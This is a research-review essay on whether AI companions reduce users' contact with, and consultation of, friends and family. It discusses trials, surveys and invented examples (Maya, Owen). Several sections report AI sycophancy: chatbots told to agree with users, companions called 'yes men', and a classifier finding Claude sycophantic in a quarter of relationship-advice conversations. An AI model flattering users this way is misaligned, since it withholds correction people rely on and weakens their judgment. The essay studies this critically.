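Time spent with an AI companion may not reduce contact with other people, depending on what the person would have done instead. If Maya used to watch television alone in the evenings, eight months of conversation with a companion may have taken no time away from other people.

Some people think AI companions increase contact with other people, because a companion can help a shy or hesitant person approach others. *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a 2026 experiment that gives this view a little support. Participants thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half of them prepared for it with AI, and half used AI for something irrelevant. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation. If Maya had rehearsed with her companion how to raise the dinner with Ines, she might have gone on to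 talk to Ines, who knew most about it. But the experiment concerned only one conversation, and months of companionship may have a different effect.

Companions may also have no effect on how much contact people have, and lonely people may just be more likely to use them. Heavy users would then have less contact than other people because they already had less before they started using the app. These accounts can all be true of different people, or of one person at different times. A man might download a companion because he is isolated, gain enough confidence from it to join a club, and later skip the club to talk to the companion.

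### The precedent of the internet

Psychologists had a similar argument about whether the internet reduced contact with other people. In *Internet Paradox* (1998), Robert Kraut and colleagues followed 169 people in 73 Pittsburgh households through their first year or two online. Those who used the internet more went on to talk less with their families at home, and reported smaller social circles and more loneliness and depression. Kraut's team called this a paradox because people were using the internet largely to communicate.

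Kraut and colleagues returned to the original respondents after three years and reported in *Internet Paradox Revisited* (2002) that most of the harms had faded. They also followed 406 people who had recently bought a computer or a television, among whom internet use was generally associated with more social involvement. Extraverts and people with plenty of support did better from it than introverts and people with little.

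One plausible reason for the change is that more of people's friends and relatives had come online in the meantime, which made the internet a better way to reach them. That reason does not apply to companions. When more people get email, every user has more people to write to, but when Tom gets a companion of his own, Maya gains nobody to talk to and may find Tom less available.

The communication researcher Jeffrey Hall and several co-authors later tested whether social media takes time away from face-to-face contact, and found little evidence that it does. Experiments in which people stopped using social media point somewhat the other way. In 2018, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks. The participants spent more time with family and friends, but also more time watching television alone.

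Trends over time can also mislead because people were already speaking less before AI companions became common. Valeria Pfeifer, a psychologist, combined 22 studies in which more than 2,000 people carried a device that recorded short snippets of sound through the day. According to the Association for Psychological Science, she found that the number of words people spoke per day fell by an average of 338 each year from 2005 to 2019, or 28% in total. If companion users talk to others less than they did a few years ago, they may only be following this wider trend, and researchers need a comparison group to tell whether companions played a part. Pfeifer suspects that people now type some of the missing words, and a typed message can still reach someone who disagrees.

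### Trials that gave people a chatbot

Three randomised trials have looked at chatbot users' social lives, although they asked rather different questions.

The largest experiment is reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Over four weeks, 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers varied whether the chatbot used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and whether the conversations were personal, non-personal or open-ended. They detected no significant effect of these conditions on loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

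Everyone in this trial used a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one at all reduces contact. Talking by voice or about personal topics made no detectable difference over a month. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier and socialised less. But participants chose how much to use it, so the comparison between heavy and light users wasn't randomised and can't establish that heavier use caused these differences.

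In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) asked 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either talking to Replika or, as a control, playing word games such as Wordle. They analysed the 155 who finished. Participants did their task 6.6 days a week on average and sent time-stamped screenshots to prove it. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, in social health (a scale that covers belonging and satisfaction with one's relationships), or in how far they thought the daily task had helped or harmed their relationships.

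Two features of the trial limit what this result can rule out. First, both groups gave up the same ten minutes a day, so any contact lost through lack of time would have been lost equally in both. The trial therefore tested whether talking to a companion affects people's social lives in a way that doing a crossword does not. Second, with 78 people in one group and 77 in the other, a simple comparison would reliably detect only a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations or more, which is a large effect for ten minutes a day.

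Guingrich and Graziano asked participants how much they wanted someone to talk to, support or company at that moment, on a scale from 1 to 5. If the companion had satisfied people's wish for company, the Replika group should have scored lower than the word-game group. It scored higher after one week (1.95 against 1.46) and after two weeks (1.94 against 1.49), though the difference had disappeared by the end of the study. This is only one of several comparisons, and people who want company don't necessarily seek it out.

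The trial also gives a reason to distrust users' own accounts. Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike reported a more favourable impact on their relationships with family and friends, with correlations between 0.61 and 0.71. But seeing it as more humanlike did not correlate with their scores on the social health scale. They may have noticed an improvement that the scale missed, or they may have rated Replika's impact favourably because they liked it.

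UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial in which Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues randomly assigned 296 first-semester university students to one of three daily tasks for two weeks. Some texted a fellow student they did not know, some texted a chatbot called Sam, and some wrote one sentence in a journal. The researchers had designed Sam to listen, validate feelings and check in on the student, as a caring friend might.

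Loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a peer and by about 2% in each of the other groups, according to 404 Media. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did. Students felt less negative after talking to it than after writing in the journal, but after two weeks they were no less lonely than the journal writers. The students expressed much less empathy towards Sam than towards each other, and Li suspects that people need to give support as well as receive it.

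Petrova (2026) notes in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that the human pairs met briefly in person before they began texting. This gave them an advantage over Sam. Most of the students were also not very lonely to begin with, so their loneliness had little room to fall.

The students who talked to Sam did not become lonelier, and nobody stopped them from seeing friends, so this trial does not show displacement. It does show what a person might lose if displacement occurred. A third of the students in human pairs exchanged contact details at the end, and each of them gained someone who might invite them to a study group. Someone who spends an evening with a companion instead of a new acquaintance could therefore lose more than that evening's contact, because people meet others through acquaintances.

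### Taking AI away

Trials that give people a chatbot can only study new users. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead tested the effect of taking AI away from existing users. The researchers randomly assigned 625 Americans who already used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers checked people's ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices. The comparison group gave up AI for a day so that both groups would feel they were taking part in the same kind of study.

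Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the group that went without AI, and the number of in-person interactions rose by 0.18 standard deviations more. These effects are small. The first would move someone of average loneliness to about the 46th percentile, and the second would move someone with an average amount of contact to about the 57th. The result for time spent socialising was weaker. In daily reports, it rose by 0.13 standard deviations more in the group without AI, a difference that was not statistically significant, although it widened over the two weeks.

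This is the best evidence that AI use reduces contact with other people, but it comes largely from people who were not using AI for company. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84.4% of participants. Relationships and personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in the conversations they shared, and a fifth of participants had never used AI socially.

The details suggest that the chatbot reduced contact more by removing occasions for it than by using up time. Zhao and colleagues found no relationship between how long people had spent with AI each day and how much they gained from giving it up. If time were the main cause, the heaviest users should have gained most. Time spent working did not change either. In written answers, 7.7% of the group without AI described turning to friends, relatives or colleagues for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as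 a recipe or ideas for work. Another 9.2% credited fewer distractions or more free time. About 42% of the group said their social interactions had improved, about the same share reported little or no change, and 9% reported worse or mixed interactions.

The study has limitations. Participants knew what they had given up and reported their own contact and loneliness, and someone who has just given up AI for two weeks may make a point of seeing friends. More people dropped out of the comparison group (26%) than of the group without AI (14%), although the results were similar after the researchers adjusted for this. All participants had also agreed to give up AI for $40 a week. People who were strongly attached to a chatbot might well have refused, and the worry about companions is mostly about them.

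People who had gone without AI for two weeks were still 0.16 standard deviations less lonely than the comparison group two weeks after the ban ended. They reported using AI less than the comparison group, but the usage records that some of them shared showed no significant difference. They may have kept up habits or friendships they had resumed during the ban.

The effect on loneliness was larger among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over time, so removing it changes more. That would fit with displacement building up slowly. But people chose when to open their accounts, and early adopters may differ from later ones in other ways.

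### Following users for a year

None of these trials lasted longer than four weeks. The longer studies observed what people chose to do, which is the main reason their results are hard to interpret.

Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over twelve months for *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026). In each of four waves, they asked about the previous four months, so they could see whether a change in chatbot use came before or after a change in loneliness. In each wave, 26% to 30% of participants had used a chatbot socially, which included asking it for advice on life decisions, as Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*.

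Folk and Dunn's results differed depending on how they measured loneliness. When they used a single question about emotional isolation, people who felt more isolated used chatbots more four months later, and heavier chatbot use also predicted more isolation four months later. When they used a broader scale of social connection, feeling disconnected again predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not predict a significant loss of connection. Folk told 404 Media that the effects on isolation were small and similar in size in each direction. He advised against calling this a spiral, because other changes in people's lives could cause both.

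Dunn's explanation is that the broader scale captures something like a settled view of oneself, which a few months of chatbot use would hardly change, while a feeling of isolation can change more quickly. This is reasonable, but Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory, and when two measures disagree in an exploratory study, it is safer to rely on the results they share. Both measures support the claim that people who feel alone turn to chatbots, but only one supports the claim that chatbots leave them lonelier. Neither measures how often people saw their friends, so a person could have seen the same people as before and felt more isolated among them.

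*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, a shorter study in three waves, also found effects in opposite directions. Students who felt supported by AI at the second wave were less lonely at the third. But feeling supported by AI also predicted later anxiety about social interaction, which predicted more loneliness. A companion could thus comfort someone now but make socializing harder for them later, though this study was also observational.

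#### Character.AI users and the problem of direction

For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented or borrowed personas, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. At the second survey, people who used chatbots more intensively spent less time with others in person (standardised coefficient −0.17), as did those who used them more for companionship (−0.14) and those who confided in them more (−0.15). People who spent less time with others also reported lower well-being. The researchers conclude that the results are consistent with chatbots displacing time with other people.

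Heavy use and little contact go together in these figures, but the figures can't show which came first. Two users might both talk to a companion for two hours a day and see friends for four hours a week at the second survey. One used to see friends for ten hours a week and gradually stopped going out. The other has seen friends for four hours a week since moving to a new city, and started using the companion to fill the evenings. The companion reduced contact only for the first user, but both would give the same two answers. Depression might have led a third user both to withdraw from friends and to start using the companion.

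Zhang and colleagues can't tell whether people's contact with others fell, rose or stayed the same over the year of their study, because they asked about time with other people only in the second survey. In the first, they measured chatbot use and how well each person was doing.

The gap matters because their case for displacement rests on a mediation analysis, which multiplies the association between chatbot use and contact (−0.17 for intensity of use) by the association between contact and well-being (about 0.14). The product, about −0.02, is the part of the link between use and well-being that the analysis attributes to lower contact. The calculation assumes that use affects contact and contact affects well-being, but it doesn't test that order. The same coefficients could result if isolated people simply choose chatbots.

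Zhao and colleagues ran a similar analysis with better timing, measuring socialising one week into the ban and loneliness at the end. People who were socialising more by the first week tended to be less lonely later, which might explain part of the ban's benefit. The researchers randomised who gave up AI but not who then socialised more, so the role of socialising is less certain than the effect of the ban itself.

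Only 37% of the people who took Zhang and colleagues' first survey returned for the second, mainly because many had left the website through which the researchers recruited them. Those who returned had used chatbots less intensively at the start and had lower well-being. The researchers corrected for the differences they could measure. They also recorded chatbot use as zero for the 108 returning participants who had given up chatbots, and got consistent results when they left these participants out.

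Zhang and colleagues note that when someone spends time with an AI companion instead of a friend, the friend loses company too. Most studies of individual users miss this effect. If Maya stops seeing Tom, he also has one fewer person who might tell him when he is wrong.

#### Replika users on Reddit

In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) relied mainly on Reddit histories rather than questionnaires. They collected Replika users' histories for the year before and the year after each person's first post or comment in a Replika forum. They matched 1,984 of these users with people who had similar histories but posted about ChatGPT and its rivals, about voice assistants such as Alexa, or not about AI at all, then compared how much each group's language had changed, a method called difference-in-differences.

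After Replika users' first Replika post, the share of their posts that a classifier marked as lonely rose by about half a percentage point more than in each comparison group. Signs of suicidal thinking also rose, by 0.6 to 1.4 points more than in those groups. The rise in loneliness is small in absolute terms, but few posts of any kind show signs of loneliness.

The method controls for fixed differences between people, such as a lifelong tendency to write gloomily, but not for a crisis that begins around the time someone starts posting about Replika. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* reports that the study's interviewees often turned to AI companions during loneliness, grief or relationship breakdown. A man whose marriage ends in May and who joins a Replika forum in June will probably write more about loneliness in the following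 year with or without Replika. A first post also doesn't show when someone started using Replika. The posts date from 2023 onwards, which includes the time when users were mourning the removed feature.

The study provides little evidence about contact with other people. Its closest measures are of activity on Reddit, and they conflict. After their first Replika post, users posted more often relative to the voice-assistant group, but less often relative to the ChatGPT group and people who did not post about AI. Talayeh Aledavood, one of the researchers, says in the university's summary that people stop reaching out over time. The Reddit data can't show that, because posts don't reveal how much contact their writers have with people offline. The claim has to rest on interviews with 18 users, mostly from companion communities, some of whom described withdrawing from other people. The interviews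 can show that some users withdraw, but not how common this is. Other interviewees had used a companion to practise conversations with people such as a supervisor at work.

### Why the findings differ

Much of the apparent conflict comes from treating loneliness and contact as the same thing. Several of the studies measured only how people felt.

| Study | Contact with people | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|
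| Fang and colleagues | No difference between types of chatbot use | No difference between types of chatbot use |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Not measured directly | No difference from word games |
| UBC trial | Not the main outcome | Fell with a peer, not with a chatbot |
| Zhao and colleagues | Rose slightly without AI | Fell slightly without AI |
| Folk and Dunn | Not the main outcome | Followed chatbot use on one measure of two |
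| Zhang and colleagues | Lower among heavier users, measured once | Part of a wider measure of well-being |
| Yuan and colleagues | Reddit activity only, with mixed results | Signs of it rose in Replika users' posts |

The only causal evidence that companions reduce contact with other people is the small effect found by Zhao and colleagues. In other trials, short use also had little effect on people's social lives. Kirk and colleagues found no measurable change in social health after a month with a warmer AI, and in a trial of sycophantic AI, Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues found no measurable change in time spent with other people.

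Participants in most trials spent little time with a companion. Ten minutes a day comes to about three and a half hours over three weeks, and even if all of it had replaced time with friends, the loss would have been hard to detect. Someone who talks to a companion for two hours every evening has fourteen fewer hours a week for everything else. Researchers can't easily assign people to such heavy use, and people who choose it differ from those who don't. Small trials are also likely to miss small effects. To detect an effect of 0.10 standard deviations reliably with a simple comparison, a study would need roughly 1,500 people in each group, about twenty times as many as Guingrich and Graziano had. Zhao and colleagues needed fewer, partly because they surveyed each person several times. The null results are therefore compatible with an effect as small as the one Zhao and colleagues found.

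Study length also matters because people usually lose friends gradually. A friend who hears nothing for two weeks will probably still answer the phone, but after a year of declined invitations, that friend may have stopped asking. A trial of a few weeks would miss this, and the studies long enough to catch it did not randomise participants. Any harm from companions could grow over time, but it could also fade, as the early harm from internet use seemed to for Kraut's participants.

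Finally, the studies recruited very different people. A first-year student lives among hundreds of possible friends, so an evening with a chatbot means missing a lot of company. Dunn told UBC that companions might be more valuable to isolated people, such as some older adults, who have less contact to lose. However, some evidence suggests that isolated people may still be at risk. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes an earlier survey of 1,131 Character.AI users, in which intense use was associated with lower well-being among people with small offline networks, especially if they mainly wanted companionship. Intense users who took pride in their use or found it meaningful scored well. In a separate survey of 404 regular companion users, Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes found that use did not directly predict loneliness,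 while factors such as the size of a person's social network did.

These surveys were taken at a single point in time, so, like the Character.AI follow-up, they cannot establish whether companion use affects contact or contact affects use. But they suggest that some people could gain company and others lose it even if the average effect is near zero. On present evidence, light use of a companion for a few weeks does not noticeably reduce contact, and regular use of AI for ordinary tasks probably reduces it a little. It is still unknown whether years of heavy companion use reduce it much. A convincing study would measure contact before people start using companions, follow them for at least a year, and record whether changes in use come before changes in contact.

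### Contact without correction

Even that study would not settle whether users lose correction. Zhao and colleagues counted how many people their participants dealt with in person, so a chat with a neighbour about the weather counted as much as a conversation with a sister who thinks one's new boyfriend is a liar. The housebound man could lose nearly all his correction by cancelling his blunt friend's Sunday visit, which would barely change an average of time spent socialising.

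Loneliness is an even less direct measure, because disagreement can make people feel more alone for a while. Maya might well have felt lonelier on the evening Tom told her about the two requests.

Researchers could instead use the messages from the texting trial, which Li and colleagues analysed for empathy and engagement, to count how often a partner disagreed with a student or supplied a fact that the student did not have. For example, a first-semester student who believes that everyone else has already made friends may learn from a random peer that the peer has not. Sam could have told the student that many people find the first term hard, but it had no experience of a first term to share.

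## Whether users stop asking other people for advice

Owen, another invented user, plays football every Thursday with the same four friends. In January his manager cuts his shifts, and he concludes that she wants him gone. A year ago he would have told Rob in the car, and Rob used to work for her and knows she cuts everyone's shifts in January. Now he talks it over with his AI companion on Wednesday night. By Thursday he feels he has dealt with it, so he and Rob talk about the match in the car instead. Three weeks later he tells Rob he has handed in his notice.

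Owen sees his friends as often as before, but he consults them less, meaning he brings them fewer questions and problems to get their view. A researcher who recorded his hours with other people would find no change, and Owen might not feel any lonelier. He told Rob about the job only after he had decided, when what Rob knew was no longer much use. Rob had not heard about the shifts, so he had no reason to mention January.

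Suppose Owen has ten such problems in six months and misjudges four of them, and his friends correct half of the misjudgments they hear about. If he brings them six of the ten problems, they will hear 2.4 misjudgments on average and correct 1.2. If he brings them only two, they will hear 0.8 and correct 0.4. He then gets two thirds less correction, even though he spends as much time with his friends as before. This assumes that the problems he still raises are typical. He loses less correction if he keeps raising the problems he is least sure about, and more if he raises only those on which he expects agreement.

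Some users describe taking their distress to AI rather than to friends and family. One respondent to the survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center told AI about being depressed and added, "I put on a fake smile so my friends and family don't worry". In the written answers that the Center published, another said they could cry to AI "instead of bothering my husband and my friends and family". Of all companion users in the survey, 39% had told AI things they would not tell other people, and 29% had used it to talk about problems in their personal relationships.

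These figures combine two kinds of user. Some tell a companion secrets they would never have told a friend, so they aren't consulting friends any less. The companion may even help them if they would otherwise have asked nobody. Others, like Owen, tell a companion things a friend would otherwise have heard, as Rob would have heard about the shifts. A one-time survey can't easily distinguish the two groups, so experiments are more useful here.

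### What people want from friends and from AI

The most direct evidence comes from Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They ran five studies with 3,075 US adults and preregistered their hypotheses and analyses. Most comparisons are between two versions of GPT-4o. The sycophantic version was told to agree with and support the user's views, while the neutral version offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. Because language models tend to agree with users even without being told to, the researchers added a step that removed any validating language from the neutral version's replies. The neutral version was therefore probably less affirming than the chatbots most people use.

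In the first study, 228 people described a situation they wanted advice on. Half rated how important various kinds of support would be in a conversation with someone close to them, and the other half rated them for a conversation with an AI. People wanted much more emotional support (understanding and care) from a person than from an AI, by 0.77 standard deviations, and more esteem support (validation and recognition of their strengths), by 0.64. They also wanted somewhat more certainty about what to do next from a person. They had no detectable preference for where they got information, meaning practical advice and new perspectives.

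This last result matters for correction because people who think they can get information equally well from a companion or a friend have no particular reason to take their questions to a friend. Rob was useful to Owen because he knew a fact about January. Owen would be mistaken to think the companion could inform him equally well, because it has never met his manager.

In the second study, 391 people discussed their situation with either a sycophantic or a neutral AI and rated the support they received. The sycophantic AI scored higher on emotional support (by 0.54 standard deviations), esteem support (0.73) and certainty (0.39), but not on information. So the sycophantic AI gave people more of what they mainly want from those close to them. But nobody in this study talked to a friend, so it can't show that the AI did this as well as a friend would.

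### After a single conversation

In the third study, 592 people named someone they would normally go to about their situation. They then discussed the situation with either the sycophantic or the neutral AI, and said how they expected a conversation with that person to go.

Compared with the neutral group, people who had used the sycophantic AI expected to need more effort to make the person understand them (by 0.18 standard deviations) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the situation enough (by 0.26). Both effects are small. On the second measure, the average person in the sycophantic group scored higher than about 60% of the neutral group. Both effects were slightly larger when the person was a friend or relative than when it was a romantic partner.

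The feeling of having talked enough is the closest match to Owen's case on Thursday. It may be justified, since someone who has had a good talk with one friend may not need to repeat it with another. But in this research the feeling came from being agreed with, and participants in the second study rated the sycophantic AI as giving no more information than the neutral one. Ibrahim and colleagues measured what people expected, but did not track whether they later had the conversation.

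### Three weeks of advice

In the fourth study, which ran for three weeks, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 participants to the sycophantic AI, the neutral AI, a challenging AI that questioned their views, or no AI. Those with an AI had twelve conversations, each on a topic they picked from a list of sixteen. The topics centered on choices that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep.

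Each week, participants reported how inclined they were to turn to their assigned AI for personal advice compared with close friends and family. They still leaned towards friends and family, but the gap was 0.37 points (0.19 standard deviations) smaller on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic AI than with the neutral one.

A gap like this can shrink because people become more willing to ask the AI or less willing to ask their friends, and a relative measure can't show which happened. The difference also appeared early and then persisted. If the companion were gradually replacing friends, the difference would probably have widened, although three weeks may be too short to see that.

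Ibrahim and colleagues also looked at what might explain the shift. Feeling understood by the AI could account for 59% of it, finding the conversations helpful for 48%, and feeling good for 34%. These add up to more than 100% because they overlap. Feeling more certain did not explain the shift. The researchers had not randomised who felt understood, so this analysis is weaker than the main result. If it is right, people can begin taking their problems to an AI without trusting its judgment more than a friend's. Owen, for example, might talk to the companion because it is pleasant and Rob teases him.

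Participants with the sycophantic AI were also less satisfied with their social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), though they spent as much time with other people. The researchers attribute the lower satisfaction to the AI coming close to matching the people in participants' lives. On average, participants with the neutral AI felt more understood by other people than by the AI, by 0.56 points. With the sycophantic AI, the difference was only 0.13. Someone who finds conversations with friends less satisfying might later bring them fewer problems, but this is a guess.

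#### What did not change

The trial had four primary outcomes, and the sycophantic and neutral groups clearly differed on only one, the preference for AI advice. The two groups felt about equally understood by other people (a difference of −0.08 standard deviations, well within chance) and scored about the same on intellectual humility, the readiness to accept that one may be wrong (0.01). The sycophantic group rated themselves about as favourably against the average person as the neutral group did (0.06). They also felt no more certain of their views after conversations than the neutral group, though they felt more certain than people with the challenging AI.

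Maya's bubble could become an echo chamber if she came to believe that her friends had never understood her. The result on feeling understood is reassuring here, because three weeks of affirmation did not noticeably push people toward that belief. But it seems at odds with the third study, in which people expected a harder time making themselves understood. Perhaps that expectation fades within hours of the conversation, or perhaps it applies only to the problem they have just discussed.

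In a further study of 1,099 people, Ibrahim's team found no increase in how much participants blamed their friends and relatives after a single conversation with the sycophantic AI.

In the three-week trial, people with weaker social networks responded to the sycophantic AI much as others did. This makes it more likely that someone like Owen, who has plenty of friends, could also be affected.

#### How far the trial can be generalised

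The effects in the trial could be larger than the difference between one commercial chatbot and another. The topics were ones on which agreement could do harm, so the two versions probably differed more than they would in an ordinary evening's conversation, and the neutral version was unusually neutral. But neither AI remembered earlier sessions, and participants had twelve conversations with a program they had not chosen. A companion that has heard about Owen's manager since the autumn might have a stronger effect.

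The comparison with a neutral AI also doesn't show how people who start using a chatbot differ from people who don't. The group without AI filled in surveys only at the start and the end, while the others reported their preferences every week. The main results therefore concern the effect of affirmation among people who all get advice from an AI.

The fifth study tested whether people prefer the sycophantic version. After three short exchanges with each of the three versions, labelled only A, B and C, 54.6% of 500 participants chose to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging version more often said that it gave the most objective advice. These choices were first impressions, which the trial of warmth by Kirk and colleagues showed are not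 a good guide to a month of use.

### Comfort with asking people

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google DeepMind researchers, measured willingness to consult people more directly. In it, 992 participants talked with an AI about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's AI had no information about them, another's received summaries of the earlier conversations, and a third's received a profile based on a long questionnaire. Before and after, participants rated how comfortable they would be asking a chatbot, an acquaintance, a friend or an expert for advice.

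By the end, participants were most comfortable asking the chatbot for advice. The researchers report that comfort with asking people fell in the first two groups, while in the questionnaire group it held steady for friends and experts. They suggest that an AI working from a questionnaire seems more obviously a machine, so people are less likely to treat it as a substitute for a human adviser. That may be right, but the questionnaire group differed clearly from the first group only in comfort with asking experts. The difference for friends narrowly missed statistical significance.

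The fall is hard to interpret because every participant used an AI. One day's topic was a relationship that often drains their energy, and a week of such questions might make anyone less keen to ask an acquaintance for help, even without a chatbot. The trial is more informative about memory, which Ibrahim's participants did not have. Akbulut and colleagues found no detectable difference in how comfortable people were asking others for help between the memory group and the group with no personalisation, but five days is very little time for memory to build up.

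### Acting on what the AI advises

People would lose little by taking problems to an AI if they treated its advice as a first draft to discuss with someone else. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on what they do with the advice. The researchers randomly assigned 2,302 UK adults to talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, either about a personal matter (health, careers or relationships) or about their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal matter said they had followed the AI's advice, as did 59.5% of those who had talked about hobbies.

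The second figure is a check on the first, since it suggests that many people will report following advice after any pleasant conversation, perhaps because they tried a recipe or a running route. But people also reported following the AI's advice on serious matters. Among those with the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed it, and the rate also stayed above 60% for the highest-stakes advice, judged by how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming it was.

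Following the advice may have been sensible, since the researchers' filter flagged potentially harmful advice in only 0.09% of the AI's messages, and blocked it. The follow-up established whether participants had acted on the advice, but not whether they first asked someone else, such as a partner or a doctor. For some, following the advice may have meant talking to someone. The strongest reason for concern about companions is that the share of participants who followed the advice rose from 73.6% to 77.7% when the AI had access to personal details about them, and a companion used for many months has far more of these details. Yet the advice brought no lasting gain in well-being compared with a chat about hobbies.

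Luettgau and colleagues told people what to discuss, whereas Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), by Judy Hanwen Shen and colleagues, examines what users choose to discuss with the company's chatbot, Claude. The researchers used automated tools to sort roughly 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026, each from a different user. In about 6% of them, users sought guidance on what they should do. Of these conversations, 27% concerned health, 26% careers, 12% relationships and 11% money.

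Among people seeking guidance, 22% mentioned having turned to other sources of support, such as family, friends, professionals or something online. This is the closest available measure of how often users consult other people, but the other 78% may have done so too, since people have no particular reason to tell a chatbot whom they have already asked, and they may ask someone afterwards. The 22% also includes people who had only searched the web. Shen and colleagues note that transcripts can't show whom someone would have asked instead. Some users said they had come to Claude because they could not get or afford a professional, so for them the chatbot was not replacing one.

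The same analysis suggests how often an ordinary chatbot behaves like the sycophantic AI in the experiments. A classifier judged that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Users disputed its answers more often on relationships (21% of conversations, against an average of 15% on other subjects), and it was twice as likely to be sycophantic when they did. Shen's team used these patterns to train the next models, and in a stress test on relationship guidance, one of them was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor. The classifier was itself a version of Claude, and it applied a different standard of sycophancy from the one Ibrahim and colleagues used. Even so, participants who got affirmation in all twelve conversations probably got more of it than most Claude users do. But Claude was sycophantic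 much more often than average on relationships, where Owen's or Maya's friends would be most likely to know something that the chatbot does not.

### Whom people ask first

Surveys of the general population suggest that only a minority still turn to AI first for advice, at least on health. In July 2026, YouGov asked 2,494 US adults where they had first turned for health information in the past three months. Search engines were the most common answer, at 24%, followed by healthcare professionals at 22%. Another 12% turned first to friends or family, 12% to health websites, and 8% to AI tools.

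Millennials were the most likely to ask AI first (11%), while Generation Z was no more likely than average (8%). But only 11% of Generation Z went first to a healthcare professional, compared with 32% of baby boomers and older people. AI may not have caused this difference, since younger people are generally healthier and see doctors less. People also often consult other sources after the first. Among millennials, 12% had used AI to prepare questions for a professional, which can make the consultation more useful. Looking up a symptom is also very different from seeking personal advice, such as asking whether one has been unfair to a friend.

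*Affective and Functional Needs in AI Use* (Wang-Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,090 people in China about seeking support from people in general, and sorted them into five groups by the kinds of support they got from AI. The 378 who relied on AI most for emotional support and company reported seeking the least support in real life, with an average score of 1.82. The group that got the least support of any kind from AI averaged 3.68.

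That is weaker evidence of people turning away from others than it seems. The difference is nearly three standard deviations, which is enormous for a survey of this kind, and the two groups differed about as much in well-being, support received and how much support they felt they needed. Differences so large and uniform may partly reflect how people filled in the questionnaire. Wang-Sun and colleagues present the comparison as exploratory and did not test it statistically. Even if it is accurate, people may have turned to AI because they received little help from others. The same explanation could apply to the earlier survey of Character.AI users, in which those with smaller social networks confided in chatbots more.

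No study appears to have counted how many people a user consults, or how often, over a year or more. The closest evidence of changed behaviour comes from a two-week trial by Zhao and colleagues, in which a few participants turned to people for help or company when they could not use AI.

In the year-long survey of Character.AI users, Zhang and colleagues asked people to describe their relationship with chatbots in a few keywords. Among those still using chatbots a year later, the share who described them as advisers for reflection and support had barely changed, from 7.6% to 7.3%. This gives no sign that chatbots had become advisers to more of them, though such a change could easily be missed in answers of only a few keywords.

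Participants also rated how much they agreed that there are people who give them support and encouragement. The average was 5.54 in the first survey and 5.28 in the second, but the people who took the second survey had started with lower well-being, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that anyone lost support. Owen would have agreed with the statement both times, since Rob would certainly have encouraged him and bought him a drink when he resigned.

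## Whether a companion can correct its user

Owen would have lost little by not telling Rob about his shifts if his companion had corrected him instead. The argument about companions assumes that the companion would not have corrected him and that Owen could not easily notice what he was missing. A companion might fail to correct him because it agrees too readily, or because its only information about his job is what he has typed.

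Developers can train a companion to agree less, but even a candid one could have told Owen little more than that managers cut shifts for many reasons. That is sensible, but it is easier to dismiss than Rob's report that his manager cuts everyone's shifts in January.

Some users recognise both problems. For *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026) interviewed 20 people who had used AI companions for between four months and five years. Two of them described companions as "yes men" and found they had to ask for criticism to get any. Another pointed out that a companion has no context beyond what the user supplies, and thought this could lead to "AI-guided delusions". The researchers recruited from Reddit communities about AI companions, whose members have often thought hard about their use, so the interviews can't show how many users see either problem.

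A long memory helps only a little. After eight months, Maya's companion still has only her own accounts to draw on. It could remind her that she called Ines thoughtful in the spring, but it would have no record of the two requests to move the date.

### What a yes is worth

Bayes' rule shows how much someone should learn from an adviser's agreement:

odds after a yes = odds before × (chance of a yes if she is right ÷ chance of a yes if she is wrong)

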